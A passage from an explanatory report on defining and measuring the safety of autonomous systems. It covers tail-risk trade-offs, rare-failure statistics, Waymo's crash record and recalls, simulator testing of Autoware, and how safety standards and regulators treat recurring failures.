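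But the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so no budget lets it raise a probability of zero. The engineers never considered diesel spills, so their model gives spills zero probability. As the tail fraction shrinks, the CVaR of the 20 m/s car rises to 14.1 m/s, the impact speed on ice, and no further, although the car would hit at 17.3 m/s on diesel.

Engineers could give "something else" a small probability, but they would have to guess its consequences, and it would change the CVaR little at ordinary tail fractions. A spill with a probability of one in 100,000 would add less than 0.002 m/s to the worst-tenth CVaR. The theorem therefore connects tail risk to robustness against wrong probabilities for known events, but it does not guarantee resilience to events outside the model. Like a robust Markov decision process, it limits only an average cost.

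### Where the definitions conflict

Caution usually reduces usefulness. In Dietterich's illustration of CVaR, the cautious policy raises the average return in the worst tenth of cases from 3.06 to 3.94 but loses much of the reward in good cases. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) calls the trade-off between average performance and robustness "prevalent" in adversarial training. In an extreme case, Tetteh and Fleming's navigation robots lost nearly all their return without becoming safe.

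Xie and colleagues suggest that the conflict arises in training because clean inputs reward a network for attending to fine detail, while corrupted inputs reward it for ignoring detail that may be false. On a scale where 1 means the two kinds of training push the network in the same direction and 0 means the directions are unrelated, they measured 0.09 for OpenVLA with corrupted instructions. Training first on corrupted inputs and then on clean ones worked better than mixing them, and success without disturbances changed by between −1.0 and +2.75 points across three models.

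Guo and colleagues' full method likewise raised average success under disturbance from 62.6 to 76.6 per cent, and it lowered success in undisturbed conditions by only half a percentage point. A trade-off is unavoidable only for a system that already makes the best use of its data and hardware, and many learned controllers don't. The braking car is different because its limits come from physics. With the same brakes and sensors, it can increase its margin only by driving more slowly.

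Resilience also conflicts with proof. Engineers can verify a fixed controller before it goes into service, but a controller that learns on the job is no longer the one they verified. The neural network verified earlier keeps the one-number machine's drift within 4 when disturbances are at most 0.2. Suppose it goes on learning and its strongest push becomes 10 per cent weaker. From a drift of 4, the worst disturbance then takes the machine to

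$$1.2 \times 4 - 0.9 + 0.2 = 4.1$$

and the proof no longer holds. Yet Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues for systems that plan in real time instead of executing fixed policies, because people and machines will have to improvise together when something unexpected happens.

A partial solution is to let the policy adapt behind a verified safety filter. But a surprise may violate the filter's assumptions, and a filter that adapts to the surprise must be verified again. Simple adaptation avoids much of this problem. For example, engineers can check the car with the ice detector completely because it has only two speeds.

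The hardest conflict is over the operator's role. Designers who want reliability under human error let the machine override the operator, while those who want resilience rely on the operator to improvise. Dietterich wants both kinds of safety. He describes organisations, such as those that run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, in which any person can halt operations, and proposes that an AI system should be able to do the same when it detects overconfidence or reduced attention in the human team.

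In the braking example, an automatic brake that acts after 0.5 seconds prevents the harm caused by a driver who reacts late on a dry road. Suppose it also prevents the driver from steering while it brakes. On ice at 20 m/s, the car will hit the obstacle at 14.1 m/s. A driver who steered instead, with the same 2 m/s² of grip, could move the car three metres sideways in about 1.7 seconds. The car would travel 35 metres in that time and would pass the obstacle if the next lane were empty. The override makes the car more reliable under the error it was designed for, but removes the driver's only way to avoid the obstacle on ice. Letting the driver steer while the machine brakes is better, but braking and steering share the same limited grip.

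### An experiment that could settle the question

Existing studies don't settle whether gains in one kind of safety carry over to the others. Li and colleagues mostly compared teams that had not trained against disturbances. Guo and colleagues varied the training but measured task success, not tail risk or operator error. A decisive experiment would train many copies of the same robot, each for one kind of safety, and test every copy on all kinds.

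Glossop and colleagues used a small version of this design. They trained policies at several noise levels, tested each policy at several noise levels, and plotted the results as a grid. A larger grid would have a row for each kind of training: standard training, action noise, observation noise, changed physics, a CVaR penalty, recovery from bad states, simulated operator errors, and a mixture. Its columns would be tests for each of the four definitions at several levels of severity, including types of disturbance that none of the policies had trained on.

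The result for each pair could be a *transfer ratio*:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\text{gain on test } j \text{ from training for } i}{\text{gain on test } j \text{ from training for } j}$$

A ratio of 1 means that training for $i$ improves test $j$ as much as training for $j$ does, and a ratio of 0 means that nothing carries over. In Guo and colleagues' results, the ratio is about 0.5 from disturbed inputs to action disturbances, and about zero from action noise to observation disturbances. General training would deserve more trust if most ratios in the full grid stayed well above zero under severe disturbances. If most were near zero, engineers would have to treat each kind of safety separately.

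The versions must be equally useful. Otherwise, a robot that had only learned to move slowly would, like the 15 m/s car, do better on most tests, and the improvement would look like transfer. The researchers could require every version to finish its tasks in the same time, or compare them at several speeds. They should also choose training settings without looking at the final tests.

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) already provides much of the software needed to test whether gains carry over. It offers more than sixty robotics and control tasks, with disturbances to observations, actions and the environment. Researchers would have to add operator errors, such as late or reversed commands, and record the harm in each episode to calculate CVaR, a measure of tail risk.

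The experiment would need roughly 2,450 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 50 to 54 per cent at the usual significance level. That rise is about the size of the carry-over in Guo and colleagues' table. The experiment would also need several training seeds, because two policies trained in the same way can differ by more than four percentage points. This is feasible in simulation, but on real robots, where Xie and colleagues ran ten trials per condition, researchers could detect only the largest effects.

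## Can rare failures be measured well enough to rely on?

A few thousand trials are enough to compare two robots that each succeed about half the time. Failures that kill people are much rarer, and specialists disagree about whether anyone can measure them well enough to certify a machine. Some would judge a self-driving car by its crashes per mile. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who thinks its cars now drive enough miles for direct comparisons with human crash rates. Others think the rates that matter most cannot be measured well enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, that test-driving alone cannot show that self-driving cars are safe, because deaths are so rare per mile.

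### Three per cent and one in a billion

The best vision program that the National Academies committee cites, from a 2019 paper, classifies 97.0 per cent of ImageNet images correctly. Its error rate is 30 million times the one-in-a-billion target described earlier. Even a program that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would have an error rate a million times the target.

The committee suggests adding radar and laser sensors that work when the camera fails. If six detectors each missed 3 per cent of obstacles, and their errors were independent, all six would miss fewer than one obstacle in a billion ($0.03^6 \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$). But heavy rain can affect several sensors at once. If a shared cause makes all six miss one obstacle in 100,000, adding similar detectors cannot bring the combined error rate below that. The engineers would need to know how often these shared failures happen,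 and they are rare events too.

### The rule of three

A simple formula gives the amount of testing needed. Let $p$ be the probability of failure on each trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

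The approximation uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which is accurate for small $p$. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. For the ten warehouse runs mentioned earlier, the rule gives 30 per cent and the exact formula gives 26 per cent.

US roads have had between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive between 214 and 273 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

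A fleet safer than human drivers can easily fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5 per cent chance of none. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would pass 74 per cent.

The smaller the reduction in deaths, the more miles it takes to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving that its death rate was 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and 215 billion if the rate was 5 per cent lower. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so they would cover 275 million in 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years. If they cut deaths by 80 per cent, about 580 million miles would probably be enough.

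Whether a failure rate can be measured well enough also depends on the target. To demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours, 1,000 machines would have to run without a failure for about 340 years. Human drivers have a far higher rate of fatal failures. At an average of 30 mph, 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles is about 390 deaths per billion hours.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had been in 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers over the same distance. That percentage is based on small counts, about 3 such crashes for Waymo's cars compared with about 58 implied by the benchmark.

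If the benchmark is exact, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8 at the 95 per cent confidence level, so the true reduction would lie between 85 and 99 per cent. Crashes that cause any injury are more common, with about 182 for Waymo against 1,023 for the benchmark. The reduction for these crashes is 82 per cent, with a narrower range of 79 to 85 per cent.

The published rates also give approximate counts of serious crashes for each area:

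| Area | Miles (millions) | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | Below 0.001% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Atlanta's clean record is weak evidence, since a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of matching it.

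All these results depend on the benchmark. Waymo's researchers build it from police records as follows:

1. They collect crashes and miles driven for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. The second figure is the one to compare with a robotaxi's.
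3. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.
4. For crashes with any injury, they raise the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police. They make no such correction for serious crashes.

The data on Waymo's own crashes come from reports that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires the company to file. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault. A crash counts as serious only if a police report records a serious injury or a death. If Waymo cannot get the police report in time, it lists the crash as unknown. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

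The benchmark describes average human driving, including drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than an attentive driver. It isn't adjusted for time of day. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow, and the comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways.

### Checks by other researchers

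In 2025 Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of Waymo's comparison, covering 56.7 million miles. They divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). Waymo also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study found two claims for bodily injury, 92 per cent fewer than for human drivers in the same areas.

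The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash descriptions from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The rate was 68 per cent below the human drivers' rate, with a 95 per cent range of 60 to 75. For crashes with non-fatal injuries it was 81 per cent lower. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure came from only two crashes.

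The size of the improvement is much less certain than its existence. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, which covers the whole urban area and is not corrected for unreported crashes or for where Waymo drives. If Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes were five times too high everywhere, human drivers would have had about 12 serious crashes over the same distance instead of 58, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 95. Even then, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of three or fewer serious crashes.

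Driverless cars have fewer injury crashes partly because some of them are empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. Jang compared severe crashes across all driverless operators and found that 28 per cent injured someone, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the difference, though not why driverless cars crash less often.

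According to Quartz, critics point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, that serious crashes are still few, and that most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. Other robotaxi companies don't publish enough mileage for outsiders to calculate their crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale", but says the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

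### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately and says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in 50 million miles of Waymo driving. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and have a one-in-three chance of none. The absence of deaths in Waymo's driving up to 2024 was therefore almost no evidence about its rate of fatal crashes.

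The longer record is more informative. Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo's count of about three serious crashes includes any deaths, so at most three were fatal. If none were fatal, the 95 per cent upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles. If one was, the bound is 1.7, still below the human rate. But if two were, it is 2.3. The comparison is rough because the human rate covers whole urban areas and earlier years.

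In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault would include this crash. Including it is fair as long as the human benchmark also counts every vehicle involved in a crash.

Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence concerns fatal crashes directly, though the results depend on the simulator.

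### Making crashes common in a simulator

A simulator can produce dangerous situations more often than real traffic does. *Importance sampling* then corrects for the change. If situation $x$ has probability $p(x)$ on real roads and $q(x)$ in the test, each crash counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

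The symbol $\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}$ is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose another driver runs a red light at one crossing in 10,000, and the car under test fails to avoid one in ten of these drivers. It crashes at one crossing in 100,000, so an ordinary simulation needs 10 million crossings to produce about 100 crashes. The engineers instead make someone run the light at half of all crossings. In 2,000 crossings they get 1,000 red-light runners and about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, so the estimate is

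$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{2{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

This is the right answer, with the same accuracy, from 5,000 times fewer crossings.

The method can fail if the engineers overlook a cause of crashes. Suppose the car also crashes at one in 100,000 crossings where nobody runs the light, because low sun blinds its camera, and this doubles the true crash rate. The test includes only 1,000 crossings without a red-light runner, so it has a 99 per cent chance of missing this fault. The engineers would then report half the true rate, with a margin of error of about 20 per cent. In the remaining 1 per cent of tests, a single such crash would have a weight of about 2 and make the estimate 50 times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but almost no individual test gives a result close to the true rate.

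On real roads a crash may require several drivers to act badly in sequence, and engineers cannot easily work out which actions to make more common. *Dense reinforcement learning* trains a neural network to choose those actions. It trains only on moments when a crash is possible, because uneventful driving would otherwise swamp the useful data. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this makes estimating crash rates between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. That would reduce RAND's 11 billion miles to between 110,000 and 11 million.

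*Adversarial search*, the approach behind AdvSim, omits the weights that would account for how often the situations it finds occur in traffic, so it doesn't give a crash rate.

*Extreme-value* methods estimate the rate of crashes from the rate of near misses. Suppose that in every million miles a car passes within 1 metre of someone 1,000 times, within 80 centimetres 100 times and within 60 centimetres 10 times. The count falls tenfold with every 20 centimetres. If that pattern continues down to zero distance, the car hits someone once in 100 million miles. If the true drop is eightfold for every 20 centimetres, the car hits someone once in 33 million miles. The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. A car that passes too close to pedestrians it has seen may hit someone for a different reason, such as not seeing them.

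### Testing Autoware

Sun and colleagues built TeraSim, a traffic simulator whose drivers imitate recorded human driving and sometimes behave dangerously. They used it to test Autoware Universe, an open-source self-driving program. From about 6,000 runs, they estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate.

During the tests, the researchers also found a fault they had not planned to look for. When another car cut in sharply, Autoware braked to a complete stop and then pulled away so hesitantly that the car behind ran into it. A test that ended once Autoware had avoided the first car would have counted this as a success.

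*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware again in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. This study used a higher human rate than the first, so the lower ratio does not mean that Autoware had become twice as safe. In separate tests of 14 basic skills, Autoware passed 6. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it hit them in 79 per cent of cases.

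Liu and colleagues describe three faults from the longer drives:

- In a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around an entering car and got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.
- When it had the right of way, Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers until they were already in its path.
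- Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. The manual already listed this limitation.

These tests show that simulated traffic can expose faults that a list of fixed scenarios might miss. They are weaker evidence that the method can measure very rare crashes. Autoware crashed so often that about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have produced 100 crashes, so measuring its crash rate didn't require a 100,000-fold speed-up. The papers also don't compare an estimated crash rate with a self-driving car's record on public roads.

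TeraSim's simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. However, TeraSim's designers use real crash statistics to set how often the simulated drivers behave dangerously, so some agreement was likely. In both studies, the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them, so its crash rates leave out vision errors.

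On the physical track, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 in ten cases, with dummies in place of a car and a child. It passed all ten, but they intended the tests only as a demonstration.

### When past rates stop applying

A measured rate describes how particular software performed on particular streets and in particular traffic. Waymo's figures combine all its software releases. Jang points out in the insurance paper that each release can change the risk abruptly, while the population of human drivers changes slowly. A fault in a new release also affects the whole fleet at once.

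If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks, each release would drive about 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about five serious crashes over that distance, so Waymo would probably notice a release that was as dangerous as human drivers. But at Waymo's rate, each release would average 0.27 serious crashes. If an update doubled the risk, the average would rise to 0.53, and the company would most likely see no serious crashes in either case. Minor crashes are more common and would reveal some changes sooner, if the fault also causes minor crashes.

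The record so far gives some grounds for confidence. Teoh and colleagues' 68 per cent reduction is similar to the 64 per cent that IIHS researchers found in 2017 for Google's self-driving cars, Waymo's predecessors, even though the technology and the areas served changed a great deal between the two studies.

New cities raise a similar problem. Jang estimates each city's crash rate by combining its own record with the average for all cities. In Waymo's first four cities, the city's own record received a weight of only 12 to 46 per cent because there was little data. Waymo has had significantly fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in all five areas it reports. Even if those areas were a random sample of cities, five successes out of five would be consistent with up to 45 per cent of cities being worse than the benchmark. Waymo did not choose the areas at random, and none gets much snow.

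Simulators have a similar problem. In the importance-sampling example, if drivers run red lights five times as often in a new city, the true crash rate there is five times the estimate.

### Data that would settle the question

The existing data nearly settle whether Waymo's cars do better than average human drivers on serious injuries in its present cities. An independent audit of the miles would remove the main remaining doubt. To judge new cities and software releases, regulators would need every company's miles and crashes by month, city and software version. At the average benchmark, showing that the cars do better in a given city takes about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or 23 million with one. Atlanta had 8.6 million miles at the end of June and, at its spring pace, would reach 14 million about five months later.

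For deaths, the distance needed depends on how many fatal crashes occur along the way. The table shows the miles at which the 95 per cent upper bound falls to each of two human rates. The first rate counts vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets, using Teoh and colleagues' data, and the second counts people killed on all US roads, as Kalra and Paddock did.

| Fatal crashes or deaths so far | Miles needed, city streets (2.2 per 100 million) | Miles needed, all roads (1.09 per 100 million) |
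|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million | 275 million |
| 1 | 215 million | 435 million |
| 2 | 286 million | 578 million |
| 3 | 352 million | 711 million |

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have passed 352 million miles in November 2026, so it may already have driven far enough to show a large reduction in deaths on city streets. Showing this would also require a published count of fatal crashes and a benchmark matched to the places where the cars drove.

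A single software release will seldom cover enough miles to provide this evidence about deaths. Even if no deaths occur, the required 136 million miles would take the whole fleet about eight months. Evidence about deaths for a new release must therefore come partly from simulation, and the simulator must be tested too. Before each release or new city, a company could publish the injury-crash rate its simulator predicts, then compare it with the real rate. Waymo's cars have about 2.7 injury crashes a week, so the company could measure the real rate to within 20 per cent after about 36 weeks of driving. Accurate predictions for several releases and cities would give better reason to trust the simulator's estimates for deaths.

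## Is a good overall record enough if one kind of failure keeps recurring?

California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 despite their low crash rate. Waymo has a strong case that its cars are safe if safety means doing less total harm than human drivers would over the same miles. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to one kind of failure, driving into closed construction zones, which had recurred after Waymo tried to fix it.

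Philip Koopman, an engineer who taught for many years at Carnegie Mellon University, is a leading critic of judging driverless cars by total harm alone. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he accepts that they should do less harm overall than human drivers, but argues that companies must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians, and must not accept driving that would count as negligent in a person. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the law professor William Widen argued that safety is a set of constraints to meet, not one total to minimise.

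Let $n_i$ be how often failure $i$ happens per million miles, $h_i$ the average harm it does, and $H$ the harm that human drivers do per million miles. People who judge by totals require

$$\sum_i n_i h_i < H$$

Koopman's view adds, roughly, a limit on each kind of failure:

$$n_i \le L_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

The added limit applies to the failure itself, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus has broken the limit even if no child was crossing.

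US law on vehicle defects is closer to Koopman's view. It defines vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to recall the product, even if its other products have a good record. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal use, including foreseeable abuse by owners.

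### The school-bus recall

US drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars had an older feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions sometimes triggered that feature while a car was waiting for a school bus.

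Waymo did not treat its overall record as sufficient when its cars repeatedly passed school buses illegally. The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided to recall the software in 3,067 cars. The fault had led to 12 citations but no collisions. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* quotes the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, but accepted that "our behavior should be better".

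The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, which records them with cameras on its buses, reported 19 to NHTSA. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had counted 23 by late January, so there were 14 before the letter and 9 after it, over periods of similar length. If the update had made no difference, there would still be about a one in five chance of a split at least this favourable. The later period also included school holidays, and some cars did not get the update until 17 November, so these counts can't show whether the update worked.

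By 9 November 2026, NHTSA had opened a *recall query*, a formal check on whether a remedy was adequate, covering nearly 3,000 cars. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Austin's counts up to January don't show that majority, so the query presumably includes later incidents or other places. Waymo replied that it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, as reported in Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). The company has declined requests to limit its service near schools while children are arriving and leaving.

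### Closed freeway lanes and the California ban

Waymo's two recalls over closed freeway lanes list 24 incidents, all in 2026:

| Date | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | The same, in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
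| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents and again on 19 May. It decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars and filed the recall on 17 June. Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Some cars had failed to recognise a construction zone, and some had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

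On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The California DMV's ban on driverless freeway operation took effect on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's reason as "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions prompted by incidents on 18 May.

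Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It took its driverless cars off freeways in its other cities too while it reviewed their performance. Waymo continued its service on surface streets and its freeway tests with a specialist in the car.

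On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for police officers directing traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions but then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that problem on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that each recall appeared to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo was then still working on a remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways. California will lift its ban when the company shows that its corrective action works, but has set no date.

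### How rules write the four definitions down

Regulators and standards bodies had to decide what to require long before these cases. Car makers use two international standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk uses of AI, and rule 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations covers the systems of large aircraft.

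| Rule | Kind of safety it requires | Evidence it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Robustness to faults, with an allowance for what drivers can correct | Hazard analysis, design and test records, calculated hardware failure rates, independent review |
| ISO 21448 | Robustness in known situations, a search for unknown ones, and tolerance of foreseeable misuse | Scenario tests, simulation, road driving against a justified target, monitoring after release |
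| UL 4600 | Any of the four, as the company's argument needs | A written safety case, independent assessment, measurements in service |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Reliability under human error, through effective human oversight | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness, and resilience through backup or fail-safe plans | The same, with declared levels of accuracy |
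| US rule 25.1309 | A limit on tail risk, robustness to any single failure, and fewer crew errors | Fault analysis, probability calculations, ground, simulator and flight tests |

Under ISO 26262, engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). A controllability score of 1 means that at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, and a score of 3 means that fewer than 90 per cent could. A total of 10 puts the hazard in level D, the strictest, while a total of 7 puts it in level A. Suppose a steering fault could kill (3) in everyday driving (4), but nearly every driver could correct it (1). The total of 8 puts it in level B. In a car with nobody at the wheel, controllability becomes 3 and the same fault moves to level D. The lower score is right only if drivers respond as the engineers expect, and Boeing's assessment of MCAS relied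 on the same assumption about pilots.

A Waymo that drives past a school bus may have no faulty part. ISO 21448 covers such cases. According to the National Academies committee, it deals with systems that function as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. Engineers sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink the hazardous groups. Closed freeway lanes have been a known situation since April 2026 at the latest. But the standard doesn't set a target failure rate, so a company has to choose one and defend it.

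Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, first published in 2020. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended conditions. The company must also define *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether each claim in the argument still holds in service. Suppose Waymo's safety case claimed that its cars wrongly pass a stopped school bus at most once in 100,000 encounters. If they did so ten times in 100,000, the claim would be false, and the company would have to fix the cars or revise the argument, even if nobody had been hurt and total crashes were falling.

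Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act were due to apply from August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components of electricity grids, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither article applies directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU rules. The provider of a power-grid controller normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body has to check the evidence.

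The aviation rule requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which the regulator's guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is. An airline's good overall record does not excuse a system that breaks either requirement. But whether the requirements apply depends on how engineers classify a failure, and Boeing had not classified unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic.

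### Whether a ban costs lives

People who judge safety by the overall record worry most about delay. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled what would happen if the US allowed driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than average human drivers, instead of waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. The early start saved more lives in nearly all scenarios, and over several decades the difference was often more than half a million lives. The model assumes the cars keep improving and the public keeps accepting them.

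Waymo's overall record is a strong argument against a total ban on its cars. By the company's figures, replacing them with human drivers for a year would add about 42 serious crashes.

California banned only freeway driving, though, and Waymo's 95 per cent figure excludes freeways. Suppose the ban removes 500,000 freeway miles a week across the country, human drivers cover those miles instead at 0.6 deaths per 100 million, and Waymo's cars would otherwise have caused no deaths apart from those in closed lanes. The ban then costs

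$$0.5 \times 52 \times \frac{0.6}{100} \approx 0.16$$

deaths a year, or one death in about six years. On the other side of the account are the closed lanes. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year. If more than one in 640 of them would kill somebody, the ban saves lives.

The record is too short to show whether the cars are above or below that threshold. Twenty-four incidents without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 12 per cent, even if the incidents were independent. At least 15 of them happened on three days, which suggests that cars with the same software made the same error at the same closure. It would take about 1,900 harmless incidents to show that fewer than one in 640 is fatal, and it would be wrong to expose road crews to that risk to collect the data.

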